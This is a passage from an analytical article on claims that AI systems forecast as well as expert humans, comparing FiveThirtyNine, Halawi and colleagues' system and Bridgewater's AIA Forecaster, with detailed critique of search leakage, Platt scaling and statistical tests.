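# Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and earlier claims that AI forecasts as well as the best humans

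## Why did critics reject FiveThirtyNine's claim to superhuman forecasting?

In November 2025, Bridgewater AIA Labs, a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, reported that its AI system, the AIA Forecaster, had matched expert human forecasters on a public test called ForecastBench. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) described their work in *AIA Forecaster* as the first that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale".

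The word "verifiably" matters because critics had disputed an earlier claim in 2024. Four research teams published papers that year suggesting that AI could forecast about as well as people, or better. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, made the boldest claim, and critics responded with detailed rebuttals within days.

### Scores, crowds and backtests

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on an event after weighing news and reports against past experience. People have long done this themselves. The case for automating it in *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, is that human forecasts are often expensive and slow and that people have biases.

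Researchers usually grade forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because an easy set lowers everybody's score.

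The most common human benchmark for AI forecasts is the crowd forecast, a single probability that combines many people's forecasts on a platform such as Metaculus. It tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. A less common and tougher benchmark is the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of forecasting much more accurately than most others.

A forecasting AI can be tested live, on questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, or backtested, on questions that have already resolved. In a backtest, the testers try to show the AI only information that was available by the forecast date. Backtests are quicker because the testers don't have to wait for the answers, but the results are meaningful only if no later information reaches the AI. When it does, this is called leakage. Leakage can happen through search results, or through training if the model's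 knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data should contain nothing) is later than the testers think.

One more tool needs explaining. Language models tend to hedge, saying 60%, for instance, when 85% would be nearer the truth. Platt scaling is a correction that testers apply after the forecast. In the form that Alur and colleagues use, a forecast $p$ becomes

$$\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

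where the coefficient $a$ sets the strength of the push. At $a = 1$ nothing changes. Above 1, every forecast between 0 and 1 except 50% moves towards the nearer extreme. With $a = \sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes about 81%. If the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.035. If it does not, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.66. Scaling is therefore a bet that the forecaster was too timid, and in this example the bet pays only if events rated at 70% actually happen more than about 76% of the time.

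### What the Center for AI Safety tested

The Center announced its bot, FiveThirtyNine, on 8 September 2024 and put it online for anyone to try. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) opens with the election forecaster Nate Silver's remark that AI would need 15 or 20 years to reach superhuman forecasting. It presents the bot as evidence that AI had already reached that level.

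FiveThirtyNine ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with no extra training for forecasting. A prompt instructed the model to behave as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting and to follow a fixed routine. The model wrote search queries and compiled the key facts from the news and opinion articles they returned. It listed reasons for and against the event and weighed each by its strength. It then adjusted for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, gave a tentative probability, and checked it before giving a final one.

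The team tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. They took GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff to be October 2023 and restricted the search to articles published before a set date. The bot reached 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field by Metaculus, gives the more revealing Brier scores, which were 0.0999 for the bot before Platt scaling, 0.0934 after it, and 0.0952 for the crowd.

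These differences are tiny. If accuracy here means the share of questions on which a forecast leaned the right way, 0.7 points on 177 questions is about one question, and the crowd's figure falls within the stated margin of error. After scaling, the bot's lead in Brier score was 0.0018, which adds up to about 0.32 over the whole set. Moving a single forecast from 43% to near certainty on an event that then happens could account for that. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the announcement, complained that the Center had not provided even basic significance tests.

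Phan and colleagues reasoned that FiveThirtyNine was superhuman because it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and such crowds are "for the most part superhuman". Their claim therefore required the bot to actually match the crowd, but not to beat it.

### Leakage through search and training

Critics first challenged the date filter. One of the Center's own example questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with the cutoff set to 1 October 2023 and opened the first result. Google dated the article 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. A bot given this page for a forecast dated autumn 2023 would also have received news from about half a year later.

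The team had tried to prevent this problem. The critic at first found code that checked only the tags giving a web page's publication date. After a comment on Manifold, a prediction market site, the critic looked again and confirmed that the code also checked for tags giving the date of the last update. But these checks work only if the dates in the tags are correct, and on many pages they are not.

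El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, later measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff, and named the Center's report among the studies that had relied on date filters or publication dates. They ran Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened, and had a language model grade the 38,879 pages returned. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated the page itself, while others had placed recent headlines beside an old article. One page had a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which settles a question about war by 2024. Another, on NATO, gave 2020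 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining in 2023, so a check of update tags would not have caught it.

In the same study, El Lahib and colleagues tested how leaks affect the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On 93 questions, it scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. With strongly leaking pages, its score improved to 0.108. Leaks would help less in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and supplied the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally appear alongside them. Still, a fiftieth of that improvement would exceed FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd.

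Even if every page had been dated correctly, search results could still have leaked information about the outcome. A commenter in *AI forecasting bots incoming* pointed out that search engines rank old articles by how much attention they get now. If Israel did invade Lebanon, later pages would link to earlier articles that had speculated about an invasion, and those articles would rise in the results. The outcome would therefore affect which old articles the bot read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related leak through retrieval models trained on later data.

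Danny Halawi, a researcher whose own AI forecaster had appeared in February 2024, noticed that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's replacement as speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson became speaker in late October 2023, and the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. This example alone proves little, because the model's assumed training cutoff was also October 2023. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that commenters had also found that the model had information about an earthquake in November 2023. If GPT-4o's training data ran past the assumed cutoff, the bot could have answered some of the early test questions from that data instead of forecasting.

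### Scaling for the bot alone

Without Platt scaling, FiveThirtyNine did worse than the crowd, scoring 0.0999 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The team scaled the bot's forecasts but not the crowd's. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, asked whether the bot would still beat the crowd if the human forecasts were scaled too.

Scaling can be a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but the bot's scaled forecasts were compared with unscaled crowd forecasts. Crowd forecasts can also be too cautious, because averaging people who disagree pulls the result towards the middle, so the crowd might have gained from the same formula. This objection follows from the Center's own scores and doesn't depend on what the bot had read. It removes the bot's lead, though finishing 0.0047 behind the crowd would still have been a strong result if the backtest had been clean.

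### Halawi's rerun

The most damaging evidence came from Halawi, who ran the Center's code, with the same models, prompts and retrieval, on 324 new questions that had all opened after November 2023. FiveThirtyNine had a Brier score of 0.195, compared with 0.141 for the crowd (lower is better).

The bot's score of 0.195 on Halawi's questions isn't directly comparable with scores on other questions, including the Center's figure of 0.0999. The crowd also scored worse on Halawi's questions, which suggests that they were harder. One commenter made the same kind of comparison in judging 0.195 not so bad, because Manifold had described its own site-wide score of 0.17 as very good. The relevant measure is the gap between the bot and the crowd on the same questions. That gap was close to zero on the Center's questions but 0.054 on Halawi's, about the same as the gap between the bot and someone who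 always says 50%.

Halawi kept the retrieval code for the rerun, so leaks through search should have improved the bot's results on the new questions too. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the training data or the choice of the original 177 questions, although two average scores are not enough to be sure.

Halawi's result was so far from the Center's that some readers wanted confirmation before accepting it, and one asked for somebody else to review the method or repeat the experiment. The request was fair, because Halawi was the author of a competing system, did the rerun alone and published the numbers in a thread on X. *AI forecasting in 2026* still describes the finding as informal. Even so, the rerun used the Center's own code on nearly twice as many questions, and rounding or the details of scaling can't explain a gap as large as 0.054.

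### FutureSearch's wider critique

On 12 September, four days after the announcement, FutureSearch published "Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting", a post examining all four of the 2024 papers. FutureSearch disclosed at the start that it had an interest in the question, because much of its own work would be obsolete if a thin layer of prompts around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. That interest could have biased the post, but most of its arguments can be checked without trusting the company.

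The post defined a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently beats the crowd forecast on a large enough number of randomly chosen questions from a good platform, and a human-level forecaster as one that matches it. By that standard, the Center's result, taken at face value, was human-level. One reader objected that the bar was unfairly high because the crowd already outperforms nearly every individual. FutureSearch replied that a few people perform at roughly the crowd's level, and that the papers themselves compared their systems with the crowd.

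FutureSearch also listed warning signs from its experience of building such systems. A bot may fail to find current information, or may find plenty but be misled by its poor quality. It may skip the simple arithmetic that many questions need, such as calculating how often similar events have happened before. Its makers may also have tested it on past events, where leakage is extremely hard to eliminate.

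Astral Codex Ten asked FiveThirtyNine's public demo for the chance that Próspera, a charter city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027. The bot cited interesting articles but never worked out the current population or its growth, and it answered 35%. It gave the same answer for 100,000 inhabitants in 2028. Such answers make it harder to believe that the bot was reasoning its way to crowd-level accuracy. However, a handful of them cannot refute an average over 177 questions, and people pick such examples because they are odd.

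*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, had a different weakness, which was that it used only 31 questions. It compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament, and found the two groups "statistically indistinguishable". *Forecasting with LLMs*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the models made their forecasts in real time, while people were making theirs, so leakage was not a problem. But a test with 31 questions may not reveal even a large difference. If the gap between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap over 31 questions has a standard error of about 0.036. An AI that was really 0.03 worse than the crowd, a sizeable deficit, would often be statistically indistinguishable from it.

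Failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality, but the study also tested for equality separately. That test counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. FutureSearch calculated that, since the human crowd scored about 0.19, a forecaster scoring as high as 0.271 would count as its equal. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 and would therefore qualify. By the same margin, superforecasters as a group, at 0.146, would count as no better than participants on the platform Good Judgment Open, at 0.195. Nine of the 12 models also had no internet access, so the combined forecast would usually miss recent events. This objection seems decisive against the claim of equality, but it doesn't affect the study's more modest finding that the combined models did better than a benchmark with no information.

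FutureSearch argued that a third paper, by Elvis Hsieh and colleagues, compared its AI with weak human forecasts. Hsieh's team had taken questions from Manifold on 15 April 2024 and kept those that resolved within two weeks. Many of these markets probably had few traders, and Metaculus had clearly beaten Manifold in an earlier comparison on shared questions. The AI made its forecasts at some later date, using Google's date filter to keep newer information out of its searches. In a sample of its reasoning, the AI based both the historical frequencies and the simulations on invented numbers because its search had found no relevant data.

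FutureSearch misread part of the Center's technical report, which said that the team sampled five forecasts per question and averaged the metrics. FutureSearch took these to be five random human forecasts, which would have made the "crowd" no better than an average user. Commenters read the passage as describing five runs of the bot, and FutureSearch agreed and withdrew its claim the same day. It still concluded that AI forecasters could already be better than average or even experienced human forecasters, but that it was very unlikely that any of them came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus.

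### How the Center responded

Phan and colleagues defended their language in the announcement, writing that by "superhuman" they meant about as accurate as the crowd, not better than people in every respect. They compared the bot to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on a standard test even though specially altered pictures still fool them. They conceded that FiveThirtyNine did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve, that it would answer even invalid questions, and that its probabilities were not always consistent. This is a reasonable answer to the Próspera example, but it doesn't answer the rerun, in which Halawi failed to find crowd-level accuracy.

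One of the report's authors also disputed the charge of leakage in comments on Manifold, saying the team had screened the articles more carefully than critics assumed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the word "superhuman" there. Metaculus invited the team to settle the matter by entering the bot in its live tournament.

The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement uses softer wording, introducing "an AI forecasting bot" and calling it superhuman only in a sense similar to crowds. As of 30 June 2026, the version on the Center's own site still described FiveThirtyNine as "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" and carried no correction.

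The faults that critics found in the 2024 claims were these:

- Search results let in information from after the forecast date, through updated pages and through rankings that later events had shaped.
- The testers took the model's knowledge cutoff on trust.
- The AI's forecasts got a statistical correction and the human forecasts did not.
- The tests used too few questions to support a claim of equality, or set a margin so wide that a constant 50% would pass.
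- The human comparison was weak, or "superhuman" meant no more than a tie with the crowd.
- In the Center's case, the headline result rested on a single backtest, with no live test behind it.

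## How does the AIA Forecaster work, and how does it differ from earlier systems?

Seven months before he reran the Center for AI Safety's bot, Danny Halawi helped build an AI forecaster that its makers believed was the first to come near the accuracy of the human crowd. The system, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), searches the news, reasons about what it finds and combines several forecasts into one. The AIA Forecaster does the same three things, so comparing the two systems shows what Bridgewater changed.

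### Halawi's system

The system first has GPT-4 write search queries from two prompts, one asking for queries directly and the other asking it to split the question into sub-questions first. For an election, the direct prompt leads to polls, while the sub-questions also lead to campaign finances and the economy. The system sends the queries to two news services and takes up to ten articles per query from each. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each article's relevance from its headline and first 250 words, and summarises those that pass. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model. GPT-4 writes every query before it sees any article, so it cannot follow up a surprising detail with another search.

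The forecasting prompt sets out mostly the same steps that FiveThirtyNine later followed. The model also restates the question at the start, and its final check is for overconfidence or excess caution.

The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4, training it further on selected examples. They generated 73,632 forecasts with reasoning on older questions and selected those that had beaten the crowd. A bold forecast can beat the crowd by luck, so they discarded any that was more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. That left 13,253 examples, and they trained on the 6,000 most recent. For each new question, the finished system takes three forecasts from the fine-tuned model and three from ordinary GPT-4. It averages the six after halving the weight of the one furthest from the median.

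Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, later than the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). The best model they tried without search or fine-tuning scored 0.208, so the system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd. Most of the improvement came from search, as the system scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without either fine-tuning or search.

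The system beat the crowd in some settings. When the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. The lead grew to 0.240 against 0.247 on the 22% of all forecasts that also came early in a question's life and drew on at least five relevant articles. The team had chosen these conditions on a separate set of questions, which guards against cherry-picking. But the win was modest, and neither the system nor the crowd predicted these questions well, since all these scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

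A blend of 80% crowd forecast and 20% system forecast scored 0.146 on the full test, slightly better than the crowd alone. The system's forecasts may therefore have contained information that the crowd's lacked, even though they were less accurate.

FutureSearch considered this by far the best of the four 2024 papers but objected to the abstract's claim that, on average, the system "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters". The gap was 0.03, and elsewhere in the paper the team had called a lead of more than 0.02 over constant guessing a "large margin". FutureSearch argued that, by that standard, the main finding could equally have been that AI was still far behind. "Nears" is defensible as a description of progress, but it misled people. When the blog Marginal Revolution posted the title and abstract, one reader commented that it was "No surprise that LLMs can match us."

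### Why a hedge fund wants forecasts

Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers, leads AIA Labs. On its *AIA Labs* page, Bridgewater describes the group's goal as an "artificial investor" that at least matches human experts in everything investors do. Politics, policy and human behaviour move markets, and many of the events that matter have few precedents for a statistical model to learn from, so forecasting them means reading and judging the news. Bridgewater says the group's systems already manage billions of dollars. It regards markets as the best test of an AI because they keep adapting and nobody can memorise the answers.

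A firm that trades on its forecasts has reason to make them accurate, but also to keep parts of its method private. Alur and colleagues do not name the two search companies whose services they compared, and their system also draws on an internal collection of news, so the results are hard for outsiders to reproduce. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built a simplified imitation that came last of seven systems on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions. However, the imitation did no live web search, and Wang lacked Bridgewater's full prompts and calibration details, so its poor result is not evidence against the original.

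### One question through the AIA Forecaster

One ForecastBench question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would show a positive return between 21 July and 20 August 2024. The AIA Forecaster gives a question like this to ten agents that work separately, each running on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each agent uses agentic search, which means it chooses each query based on earlier results and decides when it has read enough.

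Alur and colleagues print part of o3's reasoning on this question. According to the excerpt, the index, or others like it, had risen in about 61% of one-month periods. The model started from 62% and settled on 60% after accounting for the risk of discouraging news from the Federal Reserve and of thin summer trading.

The ten agents may reach different answers because some miss an article, start from the wrong historical frequency or vary at random, as language models do. A supervisor, also a language model, therefore reads the reasoning of all ten and looks for disagreements. If some agents put the historical frequency at 61% and others at 50%, for instance, it can search for the correct figure. It then gives its own probability and rates its confidence that the change from the agents' average is in the right direction. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if that confidence is high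 and keeps the average if it is medium or low.

The last step is Platt scaling with a coefficient of $\sqrt{3}$. The team took this value from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. If the previous steps had produced a forecast of 60% on the bond question, scaling would have raised it to 67%. The index did rise, so the Brier score on this question would have improved from 0.16 to 0.11.

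The published examples show why pushing forecasts toward 0% or 100% can help. When asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep a world record for another month, o3 calculated a chance above 99% for any given week, then lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. Halawi's system also tended to hedge. On the last day for Kevin McCarthy to announce a resignation from Congress, the system put the chance at 20%, while the crowd put it at 1%.

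However, Halawi and colleagues tried two other standard correction methods and found no improvement, because their system's probabilities were already about right on average. Later evidence favours scaling, which improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in two quarterly Metaculus tournaments, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

### What search added

Alur and colleagues compared several kinds of search on ForecastBench, leaving out the supervisor and the scaling. In the fixed version, the model wrote three queries in advance and then forecast from the results, much as in Halawi's system. These were the Brier scores:

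| Search method | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 | 0.1230 |
| Fixed queries | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Agentic search | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

Agentic search beat fixed queries by about 0.0034 with either provider. The choice of provider made a slightly larger difference, about 0.0043, so fixed queries to provider A beat agentic search with provider B. Alur and colleagues suspect that A did better because it answers specific questions directly, while B returns web pages with little relevant information.

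A particular search provider's advantage may not last. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus compared providers over three seasons of its tournaments and found that none gave bots a consistent lead. Bots that used more sources did tend to score better. All the results in the table come from backtests, so a better search tool may also have been better at finding leaked answers.

Earlier studies had found no benefit from search. In the original ForecastBench results, the best AI forecaster did not search, and adding search made it worse. Schoenegger's study of 12 language models also found no evidence that internet access helped. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to crude search methods. Their own results support that explanation, since fixed queries to provider B improved the score by only 0.0013 compared with no search.

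They also point out that earlier prompts often included the market price, the probability implied by trading on a prediction market. The price already reflects much of the news, so including it could hide how much search helps. On the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, supplying the price improved the score of a model without search from 0.116 to 0.103. Giving the model agentic search instead of the price improved its score to 0.085.

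This second explanation looks weaker, because agentic search helped almost as much when the model had the price. Search improved the score by 0.028 with the price (from 0.103 to 0.075) and by 0.031 without it. If prices had made the news largely redundant, the gain with the price should have been much smaller, although 76 questions are too few to be sure.

Not every earlier study had found search useless, since Halawi's system gained 0.020 from fixed queries. The mix of questions may explain part of the difference, because about half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. A news search probably helps less in predicting whether a share price will be higher next month than whether a politician will resign.

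### Why reading the forecasts is worse than averaging them

A single agent scored 0.1182 on ForecastBench, while the simple average of ten scored 0.1140. An average has a mathematical advantage here. For $n$ forecasts $p_i$ of an event with outcome $o$, and their average $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2=(\bar p-o)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the typical score of one agent. On the right, the first term is the score of the average forecast, and the last term measures the spread of the agents' forecasts. Averaging removes the last term, so it never does worse than picking an agent at random, and it helps most when the agents disagree. A gain of 0.0042 implies that the agents' forecasts were typically six or seven percentage points from their average. On another set of questions, most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts.

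In Alur and colleagues' test, a language model that read all ten forecasts and judged which arguments were strongest scored 0.1168, worse than averaging the forecasts. When the model had to pick one of the ten, it scored 0.1191, which was worse still. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers.

Suppose that nine agents forecast 30% and one forecasts 80%. The average is 35%, because the outlier gets only a tenth of the weight. A model that reads the ten arguments may give the unusual one more weight and answer 50%. The outlier may have found an important fact that the others missed, or it may have misread an article. A model that reads only the arguments has no new evidence to tell which happened.

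Halawi and colleagues had tested this read-only method and rejected it for the same reason. On their validation questions it scored 0.1691, against 0.1656 for a simple average and 0.1649 for the weighted average they adopted. Alur and colleagues attribute the read-only method to Halawi's team, which could give the mistaken impression that 0.1168 reflects how the older system worked.

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor can search to check disputed facts, and it scored 0.1125. This is much better than the read-only version, but the searching supervisor also uses the average forecast unless it is highly confident, which alone would prevent many bad revisions. Its gain over the simple average is a fairer measure of what its revisions added. That gain was only 0.0015, reported without a margin of error. Scaling improved the score more, bringing it to a final 0.1076.

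### The model underneath

The choice of model probably matters more than any of these steps. Alur and colleagues ran their system, without the supervisor, on a separate set of prediction-market questions. It scored 0.1485 with GPT-4o, the model behind FiveThirtyNine, and 0.1242 with o3. GPT-5, though newer than o3, did worse, at 0.1412. The choice of model also made the largest difference between bots in Metaculus tournaments at first. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good search, combination and other machinery help about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

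The three systems compare as follows:

| | FiveThirtyNine | Halawi and colleagues | AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4, ordinary and fine-tuned | o3 |
| Search | Queries written in advance | Queries written in advance, articles filtered for relevance | Agentic, with a further search by the supervisor |
| Forecasts per question | Unclear; the test apparently scored five runs | Six | Ten |
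| Combination | None described | Average with less weight on the outlier | Average, unless the supervisor is highly confident in a revision |
| Correction | Platt scaling | None | Platt scaling |

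## Did Bridgewater's evaluation avoid the faults found in earlier claims?

Bridgewater's main result comes from a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions with a forecast date of 21 July 2024. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.1076, and the superforecasters' was 0.1110 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues also built a harder test, MarketLiquid, from 322 actively traded prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The AI did worse than the market price on that test.

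| Test | Forecasts scored | AIA Forecaster | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, first set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, second set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Market questions in the first set | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecasters, 0.0740 | 0.43 |
| MarketLiquid | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two forecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. None of these p-values is below 0.05, which is what the team means by "statistically indistinguishable".

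### Knowledge from training

The paper gives two knowledge cutoffs for o3, the model the forecaster uses: May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both are earlier than the forecast date, so the test avoids the most obvious version of FiveThirtyNine's problem. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and later stages of training can add newer information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore advises a margin of a few months. The forecast date is nine months after the October cutoff but only seven weeks after the May one.

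The only strict guarantee that a model was not trained on the outcomes is a release date before the questions resolved. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about three months after the last of the share-price, weather and similar questions in the first set had resolved. Still, the scores suggest that o3 had not memorized many outcomes. Without search or market prices, it scored 0.116 on the 76 market questions, worse than the 0.1035 scored by a survey of the general public.

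### Leakage through search

Bridgewater's team found the same kind of leak that critics had found in FiveThirtyNine's searches. They asked one search provider about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, and got back a price from July 2025 that came from a live display on a web page. The team blocked a list of pages that often leaked, mainly those showing chess profiles, weather records and share prices.

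To estimate how much leakage remained, Bridgewater's team used a language model to check 4,411 search results for knowledge from after the cutoff. They gave the model the question, the outcome, the forecaster's reasoning and the passages the forecaster had used. The model flagged 236 results, or 5.35%. The team then checked 502 results by hand. Of the 81 that the model had flagged, only 16 were real leaks, and it had missed another 9. The team concluded that about 1.65% of all results leaked.

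That estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the judge catches 64% of leaks, because it caught 16 of the 25 in the audit. But flagged results made up 16% of the audit and only 5.35% of the full set, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. A sounder method is to apply the leak rate in each group to the full set:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Results audited | 81 | 421 |
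| Real leaks found | 16 (20%) | 9 (2.1%) |
| Results in the full set | 236 | 4,175 |
| Estimated leaks in the full set | 47 | 89 |

This gives 136 leaks, or about 3% of results. The recalculation is not in Bridgewater's paper. It assumes that the team chose at random within each group, and it depends heavily on nine missed leaks, so anything from 2% to 5% is plausible.

Even 5% would be low for date-filtered search. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 33% of the pages that Google returned, although they counted irrelevant information too. A low rate seems achievable with careful filtering. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined date filters, site blocking and a language model that screened the results. A second model then found leaks in 1.5% of the remaining results.

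However, even if only a small share of search results leak, they can affect a large share of questions, because the system runs many searches for each one. When Bridgewater's team tried the open model gpt-oss-120b on MarketLiquid, it scored 0.1076, better than the market. They investigated and found that 17% of its news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, so they rejected the result. To their credit, they published this, but they give no matching figure for o3.

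Bridgewater ran two checks on how much leaks had improved the ForecastBench score, using a version of the forecaster without the supervisor or scaling. Removing every flagged response worsened the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In what it calls the worst case, Bridgewater replaced the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags, and the score rose to 0.1166.

Both checks are weaker than they sound because they depend on the judge's flags, and by the recalculation above the judge missed about two-thirds of the leaks. The "worst case" also leaves a question unchanged if it has four or fewer flags, even though one leaked answer can be enough to compromise a forecast. Changing just two or three of the 498 forecasts from average accuracy to 50% would produce the rise of 0.0007.

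The score without any search is more reassuring. That version could not find leaked pages, and it scored 0.1230 before scaling, against 0.1140 with search. Leaked pages can therefore explain at most the 0.009 difference, and some of that must have come from legitimate news. But the system's lead over superforecasters is only 0.0034, which leaks could produce by improving the scores on 17 questions by 0.1 each. Leakage could easily explain the lead, but it is much less likely to explain all of the system's performance.

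### Leaks that the judge cannot see

Later events can also shape search rankings, as a critic of FiveThirtyNine had pointed out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

Bridgewater's judge checks the text for later facts, so it would miss such a case. Its instructions also describe every forecast as very confident and correct, which makes it better suited to catching obvious cheating than a hint that moved a forecast from 50% to 60%. The paper suggests using older search methods or searching a stored copy of the web from the time, though either may find less of the relevant news. Bridgewater's team did neither for its web searches.

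### Scaling for both sides

As with FiveThirtyNine, the AI's lead depends on Platt scaling. Its unscaled scores, 0.1125 with the supervisor and 0.1140 without, are slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110.

Bridgewater's team scaled the human forecasts too, citing FutureSearch's critique of the 2024 papers. They tried a range of coefficients, and the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even with the one that gave the superforecasters their best score. That coefficient was 1.72, almost the same as the $\sqrt{3}$ used for the AI. This answers the objection, although the lead over scaled superforecasters must be smaller than 0.0034, because scaling improved their score.

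The scaling results also raise doubts about what the headline score measures. The paper describes 0.1076 as the score of the full system, including the supervisor, but in its comparison of correction methods, scaling the simple average also gives exactly 0.1076. Either the headline score leaves out the supervisor, or the supervisor's small advantage disappears after scaling. In both cases, the supervisor did not visibly improve the result. Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than a simple average, but that test was preliminary and had no published scores, so it is weak evidence by itself.

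### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

As with Schoenegger's 31 questions, failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality, but the data can limit how large the difference might be. If the 498 forecasts were independent, a p-value of 0.15 would be consistent with the AI being anywhere from about 0.003 worse than the superforecasters to about 0.010 better. That range is far narrower than Schoenegger's margin of 0.081, and it would justify a claim of near equality on these questions.

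But the forecasts are not independent. They come from a pool of 200 questions, and *ForecastBench* uses horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days for each question based on regularly updated data. If a share price is higher after 90 days, it's more likely to be higher after 180. Murphy allows for this in some tests by resampling whole questions with all their horizons, whereas Bridgewater's team resampled individual forecasts.

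Grouping the horizons could make the range up to about twice as wide, so the AI might be 0.010 worse. This would still be much less than the 0.034 gap between the superforecasters and the general public. Another problem is that all the forecasts share one date. A rising stock market in late 2024 would have settled many questions the same way and improved the score of any forecaster who happened to lean towards higher prices. Only tests from several separate periods can average out that kind of luck.

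The second ForecastBench set is almost certainly an extension of the first, not an independent test. It has 104 more forecasts, close to the number expected from adding a one-year horizon to the same questions. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), so their answers in both sets must come from the same round. The second result therefore adds longer-range outcomes, but no new people or starting date.

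### The superforecasters of July 2024

In that round, 39 superforecasters worked for nine days. Each started with 20 random questions. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Every question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average. The benchmark uses the median forecast, which is a much stronger comparison than the thinly traded markets in Hsieh's study and a stronger one than a typical individual superforecaster.

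Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison still understates what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment relies on superforecasters in its own work for clients, so it has an interest in the answer. The paper describes the participants as "working largely alone, with minimal updating" and points to experiments in which teams beat individuals. "Largely alone" is an overstatement, since half the exercise allowed discussion. But nine days gave people who normally revise their forecasts for months little chance to do so. Matching this panel therefore doesn't show that the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters working at their best.

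### Market questions and market prices

Of the 498 forecasts, 422 (85%) were on questions based on regularly updated data, where judging the news matters less. ForecastBench's leaderboard gives these questions and the market questions equal weight. With that weighting, Bridgewater's published scores come to about 0.094 for the AI and 0.096 for the superforecasters, which cuts the AI's lead by more than half.

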